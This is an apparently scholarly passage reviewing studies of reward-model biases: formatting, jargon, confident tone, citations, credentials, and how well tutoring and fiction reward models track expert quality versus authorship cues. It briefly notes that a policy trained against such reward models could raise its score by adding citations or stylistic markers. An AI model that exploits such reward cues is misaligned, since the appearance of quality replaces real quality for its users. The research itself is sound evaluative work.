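Length, lists and technical terms tend to occur together in real responses, so it is hard to tell which one a reward model is responding to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, addressed this by changing one feature at a time. They chose 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so the same model had written both texts in each pair and its habits were unlikely to favour either.

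Three people judged each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset.

The reward models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The scoring overstates this disagreement a little, because readers could declare a tie, and a model that preferred the jargon then counted as wrong. Even so, the models preferred jargon far more often than the readers did.

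Jargon is an easy way to sound like an expert. One of the study's examples turns a plain statement that exercise helps keep blood pressure and body weight healthy into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The new sentence contains hardly any more information and most people would find it harder to follow, but it could pass for a physiologist's. A reward model that scores it above the plain version has learned to reward the style of expertise. Credential labels would strengthen this preference wherever experts use more technical terms than novices, including cases where those terms make the text harder to understand.

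The Skywork labels themselves favour jargon only slightly. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time. If jargon were the only difference between two responses, a 54.4% win rate would correspond to a reward gap of 0.18 units under the Bradley–Terry formula, which is too small to outweigh most other differences.

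Yet on the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues infer that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. They may well be right, but the evidence is correlational, and a margin as small as the one for jargon leaves room for other causes, such as biases inherited from the underlying language model.

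To counter the habit, they took pairs in which neither response showed the feature, used GPT-4o to write it into the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. After further training on these pairs, disagreement with readers fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models and the predecessor of RewardBench 2, barely changed.

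In the added pairs, GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected response. A reward model could therefore have ranked these pairs correctly by penalizing GPT-4o's style, which would again mean learning about authorship. This is unlikely to explain the gains, because both responses in each test pair had been rewritten.

The added pairs always count the feature against a response, which was a mistake for lists and excessive agreement. Disagreement between the reward models and readers rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for excessive agreement, because the models had not been rewarding these features more than readers did. Averaged over all five features, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is still about a third of the pairs.

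### A hundred pairs can be enough

Where Bharadwaj and colleagues inferred the influence of the training data from correlations, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, changed the data and trained new reward models. They started with preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 and deleted every pair in which a response contained the format they were studying, either bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the winner had the format and the loser was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 fresh pairs that differed only in the format:

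| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The collection had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% of it is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to make a reward model with no preference about lists prefer them seven times in ten.

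So few pairs are enough because no other pairs contradict them. The deletions had removed all other evidence about lists, and the two texts in each added pair differed only in whether they had a list. Ordinary preference data contains counterexamples, so a habit would presumably take more pairs to form. Credential-labelled data is closer to the experiment in this respect, because no pair counts against a phrase that only the experts use. But real expert and novice texts also differ in many other ways, so the phrase would account for only part of the learned difference in reward.

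Cleaning the data may not solve the problem. In the first row of the table, the reward model that had never seen bold text in a training pair still preferred it 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also lost 57% of their full training set when they removed every pair with bold text or lists, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging everything else.

They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one trained to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it. Keeping only the second score cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Because someone has to name the format in advance and count it, the method is much harder to apply to an expert's way of writing than to asterisks.

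### Confident tone, links and claimed credentials

People also associate confidence with expertise, and reward models overvalue it. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including the highest-scoring one on RewardBench 2, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of otherwise unchanged answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they often switched to a wrong answer that sounded certain. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, although the hedged version is less misleading.

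In a second test, the researchers added a label, "confidence: low", "medium" or "high", to the correct answer and checked which label earned the highest score. A sensible reward model would score "high" above the other labels mainly on questions that it gets right itself. The correlation between favoring "high" and getting the question right was 0.35 for the best of the five models and practically zero for the worst. Correcting a different bias can also increase the preference for confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty on length made a policy overconfident.

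Credential labels could strengthen or weaken a reward model's preference for confident answers, depending on the field. A doctor who knows how many conditions share a symptom may hedge more than a student does, and pairs that favour the doctor's text would then teach the model to score hedging higher. In a field where experts answer directly and novices hesitate, the same kind of label would teach it to score certainty higher.

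A link to a source is also a sign of authority, and Zhang and colleagues included links among the formats they tested on existing models. Given two otherwise identical responses, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the one with the link 87.25% of the time. Among the reward models, two conventional Bradley–Terry models chose the response with the link 64.5% and 62% of the time, while one that scores several aspects of quality separately chose it 27% of the time. The tests didn't examine whether the linked page supported the claim.

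There is even less direct evidence about stated credentials, such as an answer that begins "As a cardiologist". The closest large study tested language models responding to claims rather than reward models scoring responses. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or fabricated citations to true and false claims and gave them to seven models. Both kinds of citation raised the rate of hallucination, or made-up content. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the cited journal or conference and the author details given in the citation made almost no difference.

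If reward models behave similarly, their scores would depend more on whether an answer contains a citation than on how impressive the citation is. A policy trained against such a reward model could then raise its score with any citation. But nothing in particular would have trained the models in this study to respond to prestige. Training a reward model on doctors' answers against students' would encourage this, because mentions of a clinic, a speciality or years of practice would mostly appear in the winning texts.

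## Expert against novice tutors: what 84 per cent accuracy measures

Tutoring is the field where researchers have come closest to measuring what a reward model responds to when it prefers an expert's text to a novice's. In Bridge, a dataset that pairs novice tutors' replies with teachers' revisions, a small reward model scores the teacher's version higher 84% of the time. This is much weaker evidence that the model recognises good teaching than it would otherwise be, because the novices in Bridge have a distinctive way of writing that the model could be detecting instead.

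### How the pairs came about

Wang and colleagues took their chats from an online service that tutors children in first to fifth grade, mostly at schools with many low-income families. To find mistakes, they searched the transcripts for three messages in a row: a question from the tutor, an answer from the child, and a message from the tutor containing "incorrect", "not quite", "bit off", "good try", "great try", "effort" or "recheck". The search works because tutors on this service use templates to respond to mistakes. The matching tutor message is also the novice reply in each pair, so every novice reply in Bridge should contain at least one of these seven expressions.

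The teachers worked more slowly, taking between 2 and 10 minutes on each item. Before writing, a teacher classified the child's error (such as a guess or a careless slip), chose a strategy such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, and stated its purpose. Some strategies needed more than one message, so the teachers could also make up the child's next answer and respond to it.

The novices had to reply while a child waited, and they had none of these aids, so some of the difference between their replies and the experts' comes from time and procedure, not expertise. GPT-4's results suggest that the procedure matters a good deal. Blind raters scored replies on a scale from −2 to 2, and the experts averaged 1.26. GPT-4 averaged 0.54 when it simply answered and 1.02 when it first went through the same three steps.

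The raters also found the experts' replies more useful (1.19), more caring (0.86) and more human-sounding (0.78). But these novices are easy to beat. Wang and colleagues tried three language models under four sets of instructions, and on average the raters preferred all twelve combinations to the novices. GPT-4 averaged 0.32 even when it followed an error type, strategy and purpose picked at random.

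### What the novices' replies lack

Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, looked at the replies criterion by criterion. Their dataset, MRBench, contains 192 maths conversations in which a student has just made a mistake or become confused. Each comes with replies from a human tutor and seven language models. Sixty of the conversations are from Bridge and have both a novice's and an expert's reply. Annotators checked every reply against eight criteria:

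| Criterion | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 43% | 76% |
| Shows where the mistake is | 17% | 63% |
| Does not reveal the answer | 80% | 91% |
| Gives correct and relevant guidance | 12% | 67% |
| Makes clear what to do next | 2% | 76% |
| Fits what the student said | 50% | 79% |
| Has an encouraging tone | 90% | 92% |
| Sounds human | 35% | 88% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the experts' figures cover all 192 conversations, 132 of which come from MathDial, a set of chats between human teachers and a language model playing the student. The annotators were also computer scientists who weren't required to have teaching experience. The differences are still very large. Only one of the 60 novice replies made clear what the child should do next.

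In the last row, annotators thought barely a third of the novices' messages sounded human, a smaller share than for any of the seven language models, even though people sent all of the novices' messages. This is presumably because of the templates.

The novices' replies are also shorter, averaging 45 characters in the 60 Bridge conversations against 75 for the experts. Length and quality are hard to separate, since a tutor who writes only "That was a good try" has not given the student a next step.

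### Training on criteria, testing on credentials

Macina and colleagues wanted an automatic score for how well a tutor's reply guides a student without giving the solution away. They built a reward model on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tried several training sets. In each set, the preferred response was the one that better met a teaching criterion. They tested the reward model on 482 pairs from Bridge.

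| Training data | Preferred response | Rejected response | Accuracy on Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, school maths problems (22,753 pairs) | A question leading to the next step | The solution step itself | 0.60 |
| MathDial (3,615 pairs) | A teacher's message that probes or focuses the student's thinking | Part of the solution | 0.77 |
| MRBench (4,521 pairs) | The reply that meets more of the eight criteria | The reply that meets fewer | 0.80 |
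| MRBench and MathDial | As above | As above | 0.84 |

Credentials serve as labels only in the test data here. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, describe Macina and colleagues' training data as coming partly from expert and novice responses, but Macina and colleagues list no training pairs labelled by authorship.

Novice replies do enter the training data through MRBench, which includes them for 60 Bridge conversations. Each can be paired with up to eight other replies to the same conversation, giving as many as 480 of the 4,521 pairs. Since the novice replies met so few criteria, they must have been rejected in nearly all of these pairs. Macina and colleagues kept these conversations out of the test, but the templates recur in other conversations, so the reward model could have learned during training that a reply with "good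 try" tends to be rejected.

The MathDial result limits how much this can matter. MathDial contains nothing from Bridge, yet a reward model trained on it alone still picked the expert 77% of the time. In the GSM8k pairs, the preferred response is always a question and the rejected one never is, so a model could get them all right by spotting questions. Training on those pairs gave only 60% accuracy on Bridge, which suggests that the better models have learned more than to spot questions.

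Macina and colleagues chose the final model because it had the highest accuracy on these 482 pairs, which makes 0.84 slightly optimistic. The difference between 0.80 and 0.84 is about 19 pairs.

Other methods did much worse. Language models acting as judges scored below 0.7, even with a prompt that listed the teaching criteria. Two general-purpose reward models that rank highly on RewardBench scored only slightly above chance. Macina and colleagues suggest that a better chat response and a better teaching response are different things. This is plausible, since the blind raters in Bridge readily preferred the experts.

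They also trained a small classifier for each of six criteria and tested each separately on the Bridge pairs. The classifier for whether a reply makes clear what to do next reached 0.78, while the others scored between 0.39 and 0.63. The same criterion also showed the widest gap between novices and experts in the MRBench annotations. A reward model could therefore get close to 0.84 just by checking whether the tutor has given the child something to do. Giving the child something to do is only one part of good teaching, and hardly any of these novices did it.

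### The same model on pairs that people compared

Petukhova and Kochmar tested the finished reward model on two sets of pairs. They couldn't tell exactly which Bridge pairs Macina and colleagues had used, so they made their own set of 181 from Bridge's test portion, leaving out any conversation that also appears in MRBench. The model scored 0.83 on this set. It scored 0.69 on 414 pairs of MRBench replies for which people had read both replies and chosen the better one.

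They also trained their own reward model, a third of the size of the older one, on MRBench scores and synthetic pairs. It matched the older model on Bridge, at 0.83, and did better on the human-judged pairs, at 0.74.

Their explanation is that Bridge is too easy. Novices' replies are usually much weaker than experts' and full of generic feedback such as "try again" or "check your answer", so the test may overestimate how well a reward model judges teaching.

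The 14-point drop is too large to be chance, but the two tests differ in more than how the labels were set. Petukhova and Kochmar gave every MRBench reply a quality score out of 4.55, a weighted sum of the eight criteria. For each conversation, their annotators judged every pair with scores within half a point of each other but only three to five of the pairs further apart, so most of the test pairs are close in quality. The writers also differ, because most MRBench replies come from language models. A reward model that ignored authorship would also have been less accurate on these pairs than on Bridge.

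People also found the closer pairs harder to judge. Four annotators agreed perfectly on the pairs they all judged when the quality scores were more than half a point apart. On closer pairs, their agreement fell to 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so it would be unreasonable to expect a reward model to score near 100% on them.

In one conversation, a child works out 6 × 9 + 2 and answers 99. One reply explains that multiplication comes before addition and tells the child to try again. The other is "Great try! What was your first step?" The explanation has the highest possible quality score, 4.55, while the question has 3.30 because it doesn't show where the mistake is. A label based on these criteria would favour the explanation, but the annotators preferred the question because it guides the child towards finding the mistake. The reply they preferred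 also opens with one of the novices' stock expressions.

The human-judged test also has weaknesses. All four annotators have degrees in computer science or natural language processing, and experienced teachers might choose differently. Only one annotator labelled some of the pairs, and Petukhova and Kochmar inferred 77 of the 414 from other judgements (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). The older model had trained on MRBench and may have seen some of the test replies, which would inflate the 0.69. The 17 training mixes scored between 0.67 and 0.74 on the same 414 pairs, and the 0.74 comes from one of the two best, so some of its lead is probably luck.

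### Good teaching or stock phrases

Decent evidence suggests that the reward model does more than spot templates. Wang and colleagues print nine of the teachers' replies as examples, and six of them also contain one of the seven stock expressions, usually "Great try!" If that share held across the dataset, a rule that picks the reply without a stock expression, and guesses when both have one, would be right about 67% of the time, well short of the reward model's 84%.

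Macina and colleagues also print ten novice replies with the range of scores that each received. All ten contain a stock expression, so the presence of one can't explain the differences in score. One novice wrote "You made a good try" and then asked whether the value in the tens place was below 5, and that reply scored in the top quarter. The bottom quarter included "That was a good try" on its own and a reply in which the novice gave away the answer and asked if the step made sense. A model that had learned something about teaching would rank the replies this way, but ten chosen examples can't establish that this one had.

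Another of their examples is less reassuring. A student has to price croissants for 24 people who will eat two sandwiches each. The student correctly multiplies 24 by 2, then wrongly doubles the result by assuming two croissants per sandwich. The reward model rightly gives its lowest scores, between −5.09 and −3.68, to three replies that confirm the wrong answer. But it gives its second-highest score, 7.47, to a reply that calls the work a great start and asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2. This reads like a good teacher's question, but it asks about a step the student got right. Macina and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a question about the exact step with the error.

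The simplest explanation for these accuracies is that Bridge mixes easy pairs with ordinary ones. Suppose the reward model is always right when the novice sent an empty stock phrase, and right 69% of the time otherwise, as on the human-judged pairs. It would reach 84% if just under half of the novices' replies were stock phrases of this kind. That is plausible, since 53 of the 60 novice replies in MRBench lacked fully correct and relevant guidance.

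A model is right to mark an empty reply below a helpful one. But as with the marker phrase in the earlier two-feature example, the accuracy score can't show whether the model did so because the reply gave no help or because it recognised the tutor as a novice.

The tutoring model beat general-purpose reward models by roughly 30 points on Bridge. Its lead was only five points on the human-judged pairs, where a newer general model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 0.64. Some of the narrowing may come from improvements in Skywork, but most of the tutoring model's advantage seems limited to pairs like Bridge's.

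The ratings also measure how well the experts met teaching criteria, which is not quite the same as how much they helped children. Teachers rated the replies, and Wang and colleagues note that students might see them differently. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,490 tutoring chats and found that students using real educational chatbots often ignore guiding questions and steer the conversation towards what they want. Tutoring benchmarks mostly assume that students will follow the guidance. Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring it isn't necessarily bad for learning, because the student may have a different goal from the tutor. Four of their five real-world datasets come from universities, so the finding may not apply to nine-year-olds. Still, it means that a reward model could learn the criteria perfectly and overrate a guiding question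 that the student doesn't need.

### Experienced teachers on close and clear pairs

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a tutor by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that grades whole conversations on eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support. Chang and colleagues trained the reward model on 803,000 examples graded by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. To check it, they sampled 300 pairs of conversations, each pair covering the same problem and the same simulated student. Two experienced teachers compared the conversations in each pair without knowing which tutor had produced which, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

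The table shows how often three models agreed with the teachers. Another Gemini model's scores determined which pairs counted as close.

| Model | Close pairs | Middling pairs | Clear pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's reward model | 69.3% | 76.5% | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.1 as a judge | 68.0% | 71.6% | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| MathTutorBench's reward model | 45.3% | 54.9% | 50.4% | 50.7% |

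The percentages imply 75 close pairs, 102 middling ones and 123 clear ones, so PEARL got just one more close pair right than GPT-5.1. Chang and colleagues don't say how often the two teachers agreed before their discussion, so it is hard to know how much better than 69.3% any model could do.

For PEARL's reward model, agreement differs by 25 points between close and clear pairs, even though the same teachers labelled both. This gap is larger than the 14 points that the MathTutorBench model lost between Bridge and the human-judged pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs could explain that whole drop even if authorship had no effect. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the pairs were. A tutor model in training produces similar replies, so the figure for close pairs is more relevant when using the reward model to improve a tutor.

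In the last row, the reward model that picked the expert 84% of the time agrees with these teachers at about chance level. Difficulty can't explain this, because the model does no better when the difference is clear. Macina and colleagues built it to score single replies, so whole conversations are an unfair test, which may fully explain the result. Still, its success at telling experts from novices did not carry over to telling a good tutoring session from a bad one.

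## Professional writers, human stories and expert edits

While building StoryReward, a reward model for fiction, Xia and colleagues first trained on pairs in which a person wrote the chosen story and a language model wrote the rejected one. Training converged quickly, but the resulting model picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

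They attribute this to the large gap in quality between the human and machine stories and to surface differences that gave the reward model a shortcut. This is consistent with the loss, because once one feature separates the pairs, training does little to teach the model another.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the failure, though. In 509 of the 1,133 sets of four in their benchmark, StoryRMB, the right answer is the only story by a person. A model that could only recognise human writing would get all 509 right and, by guessing on the rest, score about 59%. This model scored half that. It evidently hadn't learned to recognise human writing in general, and may have learned only what distinguished the particular stories it trained on. The machine stories in those 509 sets may have lacked the same telltale features, since Xia and colleagues had told the models to write "as if written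 by a thoughtful novelist, not an AI".

### Making the pairs closer

Xia and colleagues replaced the direct contrast with three constructions that leave the two stories more alike:

| Construction | Chosen story | Rejected story | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise back-generation | A person's story with more readers | A person's story with fewer readers | About 6,000 |
| Prompt-guided rewriting | A person's story | A language model's rewrite of it | About 30,000 |
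| Human-guided continuation | A model's story, written with a person's text to draw on | A model's story, written without it | About 10,000 |

In back-generation, GPT-4o receives two stories from the same genre or the same author's column and invents a premise that could have led to both. People wrote both stories, so the label reflects popularity instead of authorship. Language models wrote both stories in the continuation pairs, though the chosen one may carry traces of the human text behind it. Xia and colleagues checked 20 of these pairs as well.

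Only the rewriting pairs are still labelled by the rule that the human version is better. The rewrites usually change a story's tone or one part of it, such as the ending. Xia and colleagues describe them as deliberately damaged, but some of the instructions they print are for improvements. One is to make plain narration "more evocative, poetic, and rhythmical", and another is to add inner conflict to make a passage more vivid. If the model followed these instructions well, the label is wrong. The check on 20 samples can't rule out many such errors. Even if the human story had been judged better all 20 times, the true error rate could be as high as 14% (the usual 95% limit), or about 4,000 pairs.

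The rest of the roughly 100,000 training pairs contain only stories by language models. In some, a larger model judged two stories, and others pair a larger model's story with a smaller model's.

StoryReward scored 75.0% on the benchmark when built on Qwen3-8B and 61.4% when built on Llama 3.1. The best existing system, GPT-4o used as a judge, scored 66.3%. The best existing model trained specifically to give scores, ArmoRM, scored 49.7%.

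To measure what each method of constructing pairs contributed, Xia and colleagues replaced its pairs with the same number of pairs that favoured a larger model's story over a smaller one's. Accuracy fell to 69.9% without the rewriting pairs, 72.8% without the continuations and 73.9% without back-generation. The loss per thousand pairs was about 0.2 points for all three methods, but there were far more rewriting pairs.

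### The benchmark's own labels

StoryRMB gets its labels in two ways. For 624 premises, language models wrote all four stories and four other language models scored them. The scorers disagreed strongly on 230 premises, so people ranked those stories themselves. For the other 394, people checked the models' ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide.

The other sets pair one human story from WritingPrompts, a collection of short stories that people posted online, with three machine stories. Xia and colleagues presumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators, who were students of English, to confirm it. They dropped the 91 of 600 cases in which annotators were unsure, leaving 509. This is better than a label based only on credentials because someone read the stories. But asking annotators to confirm that the human story is the best invites agreement more than a blind comparison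 would.

It also means that nearly half of the benchmark rewards a preference for human authors. The imaginary human-text detector would score 59%, nine points above ArmoRM and two above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Existing reward models did much worse on the sets with a human story than on the others, and StoryReward did better on them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward lags on the machine-only sets, and suggest that it struggles to pick the best of several good, similar stories.

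A widely used method of scoring stories with a language model agreed with the labels on 94% of the machine-only sets and 54% of the sets with a human story. The first figure is inflated because language models had helped to set those labels, but the gap is still large.

The best evidence that StoryReward learned something about stories comes from a separate test in which recognising human writing couldn't help, because Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the stories. It wrote 16 for each of about 100 premises, and two annotators ranked them, with a third settling disagreements. Xia and colleagues then compared the story StoryReward scored highest with the one another reward model scored highest. The annotators had ranked StoryReward's choice lower less than 30% of the time.

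StoryReward also seems to favor varied sentence lengths, which are more typical of human prose than of language models' writing. People more often mix very short sentences with very long ones. Xia and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when extreme lengths are common. The stories StoryReward chose had kurtosis 11.8% higher than the stories the benchmark marks as best, and 12.8% higher when it chose wrongly. The stories ArmoRM chose had kurtosis 23.6% lower. Varied sentence lengths may well make a story better to read, but they don't make up for a dull plot. Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward treats them as a sign of quality because its training data contained so many human stories.

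### Edits as labels

An editor's corrections can also supply preference pairs. The draft and the edited version tell the same story in mostly the same words, so they differ much less than a novelist's page and a chatbot's do.

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) introduced LAMP, the main collection of this kind. Its builders took paragraphs from publications such as the *New Yorker* and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) then wrote paragraphs from these instructions. Eighteen writers who had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US postgraduate degree for creative writers, improved the models' paragraphs as they saw fit.

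The first release had 1,057 paragraphs and 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. The writers tagged each edit with a reason. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. One writer cut "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart" from a description of rain.

After finishing a paragraph, each writer scored both the original and the edited version from 1 to 10, so the experts were judging their own edits. Writers also used the scale differently. One typically gave unedited drafts a 7, while another typically gave them a 2. The researchers rescaled LAMP's scores to correct for this.

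Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3, and the passages they marked overlapped by a little over half. Two of them called "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and rewrote it, while the third considered it redundant and deleted it. All three disliked the phrase, but their edits produced three different versions, and a reward model learns from those versions.

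LAMP also contains many authorship markers. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine paragraphs, and phrases such as "a sense of" and "the weight of" were common in those paragraphs but rare or absent in the published ones. Editors often removed such phrases. A reward model could therefore learn to penalise them as signs of machine authorship instead of as bad writing, although here the two overlap a great deal.

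### What the writing-quality models learned

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM) on 1,000 pairs from an enlarged LAMP of 1,282. The best version is built on ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model designed to process text rather than generate it. They trained it jointly to identify which of two paragraphs had been edited and to predict the writer's score for a single paragraph.

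They tested it on five datasets, along with Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. They treated Pangram as a reward model by assuming that the more human-looking text was better:

| Dataset | What decides the label | WQRM | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Rule: celebrated author over machine imitation | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Style Mimic | Rule: celebrated author over MFA student's imitation | 67.3% | 47.3% |
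| Art or Artifice | Three experts' rankings | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | Three professional writers' rankings | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| LM Arena | Choices by a website's users | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

Pangram, which does not measure prose quality, beats every language model and general reward model in the comparison, including GPT-4o at 40.9%. Most of its advantage comes from Synthetic Mirror, where authorship alone determines the label. Chakrabarty and colleagues count Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic among the datasets with expert judgements, but in both they presume that the celebrated author's version is better. Without those two datasets, WQRM's average falls to 68.1% and Pangram's to 59.2%.

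The LAMP test set is the most informative of the test sets. For each instruction, the three writers ranked a machine's draft, a machine-edited version and a human-edited version. All three began as machine drafts, so detecting machine text would be of little help in ranking them. WQRM scored 72.6% on this set, which suggests that it learned something about what writers like from training on edits. It did no better than guessing on LM Arena, where the general public chose the preferred responses, although Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that those labels may be noisy.

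They also tested WQRM on new writing. For each of 100 machine drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, a model trained to edit produced 20 revisions. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision that WQRM scored highest, with three writers ranking each set.

WQRM's choice had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with WQRM on 66% of comparisons. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. Language models wrote all the texts, so WQRM couldn't have succeeded by detecting human authorship. Credential labels alone don't guarantee that agreement will rise with the score gap, and the writers' scores in the training data probably helped here.

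A later experiment in the same paper again bases scores on credentials. Chakrabarty and colleagues worried that WQRM, trained only on edited machine text, would underrate very good human writing. So they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. Nobody had rated these paragraphs, so even an excellent one by a student would score below a weak one by an award-winning author.

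The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Language models with short prompts got medians between 4.8 and 6.6. With detailed prompts, the newest models reached about 7, below the 8.6 for MFA students. Chakrabarty and colleagues read this as evidence that language models write far worse than trained people. They may be right, but the retrained model would produce the same ranking if all it had learned was that human prose scores between 7.5 and 10.

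### The same reward model at 24 per cent

WQRM scored 74.3% on its own benchmark but 24.0% on StoryRMB, the four-way test from StoryAlign, which is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the gap arises because WQRM's benchmark has two options per question and StoryRMB has four. A model that wins 74.3% of pairwise comparisons would beat three rivals about 41% of the time if the three results were independent. In practice it should do better, because a story that beats one rival is more likely to beat the others. The format therefore explains a fall from 74.3% to somewhere above 41%, and something else must explain the rest of the fall to 24.0%.

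Length is one obvious possible explanation. WQRM was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, while stories in StoryRMB average about 3,000. Removing a cliché can improve a paragraph a good deal but makes very little difference to a ten-page story, which depends more on plot and character. Yet WQRM scored 80.6% on Art or Artifice, whose stories are 1,500 to 3,000 words long. That score comes from only 12 prompts and 72 distinct comparisons, so it isn't strong evidence that WQRM can judge long stories.

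The labels differ too. Most of WQRM's training labels came from professional writers' judgments, while for 394 of the StoryRMB sets, language models proposed the ranking and students checked it. GPT-4o was the best existing system on StoryRMB and the worst on the writing-quality benchmark. The two tests evidently reflect different tastes, so a model trained for one might score poorly on the other without being a bad judge of prose.

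WQRM's performance on the sets with a human story is harder to excuse. It almost never failed to tell a *New Yorker* author from a machine imitation. If that ability had carried over, it would have got the 509 human-story sets right and scored at least 45%. It scored 24.0%, or 272 correct answers in total, so it chose the human story in at most about half of those sets, and probably far fewer. WritingPrompts contributors don't write like Alice Munro, and the machine-written stories came from newer models. WQRM seems to have learned to distinguish celebrated authors from 2024's language models, rather than people from machines in general or good stories from bad ones.

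### Taking away the easy clues

Judges can often identify the better of two texts from errors, false statements or length, without considering style. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset designed to remove those clues. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, in genres ranging from poetry to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote all of the texts, so there is no human author to recognise.

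Its builders first discarded the roughly 15% of responses with serious errors or clear departures from the instructions. Annotators with eight hours of training scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

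The four conventional reward models, which output a single score, averaged 52.7%. The best generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging creative writing may require explicit reasoning.

The results support a more modest conclusion, because the 81.8% is one model's score in one language, whereas the 52.7% is an average over four models and both languages. The three generative models average 64.6%, and one of them, with the same number of parameters as the best model, scored only 56.8% in English. Large general-purpose models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reason at length did no better than the others, so reasoning before choosing doesn't seem to be enough.

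The average for conventional models may also include a copying error, because two of the models have almost identical English results in every genre. Leaving out one of the two rows moves the average only to 53.5%. One conventional model scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, well above what luck could produce.

The builders also did not fully control for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts inflate that difference, but the medians are still 962 and 792, so a rule favouring longer texts would probably do better than chance.

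The main finding holds despite these reservations. Most reward models that do well on ordinary tests judge style poorly when both texts are competent. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, for example, preferred the celebrated author in 90.3% of Synthetic Mirror pairs but scored only 53.1% on the English pairs here. A high score on pairs of famous authors and machines is very weak evidence that a reward model could help a language model choose between two of its own decent drafts.

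### Trained writers against machines, with the names hidden

All of these datasets leave open whether readers would prefer the credentialed author's work if they didn't know who had written what. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading MFA programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

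The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same assignment as the writers, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. In a second condition, they fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Readers saw only the two excerpts when judging quality, but they also saw the original author's passage when judging style.

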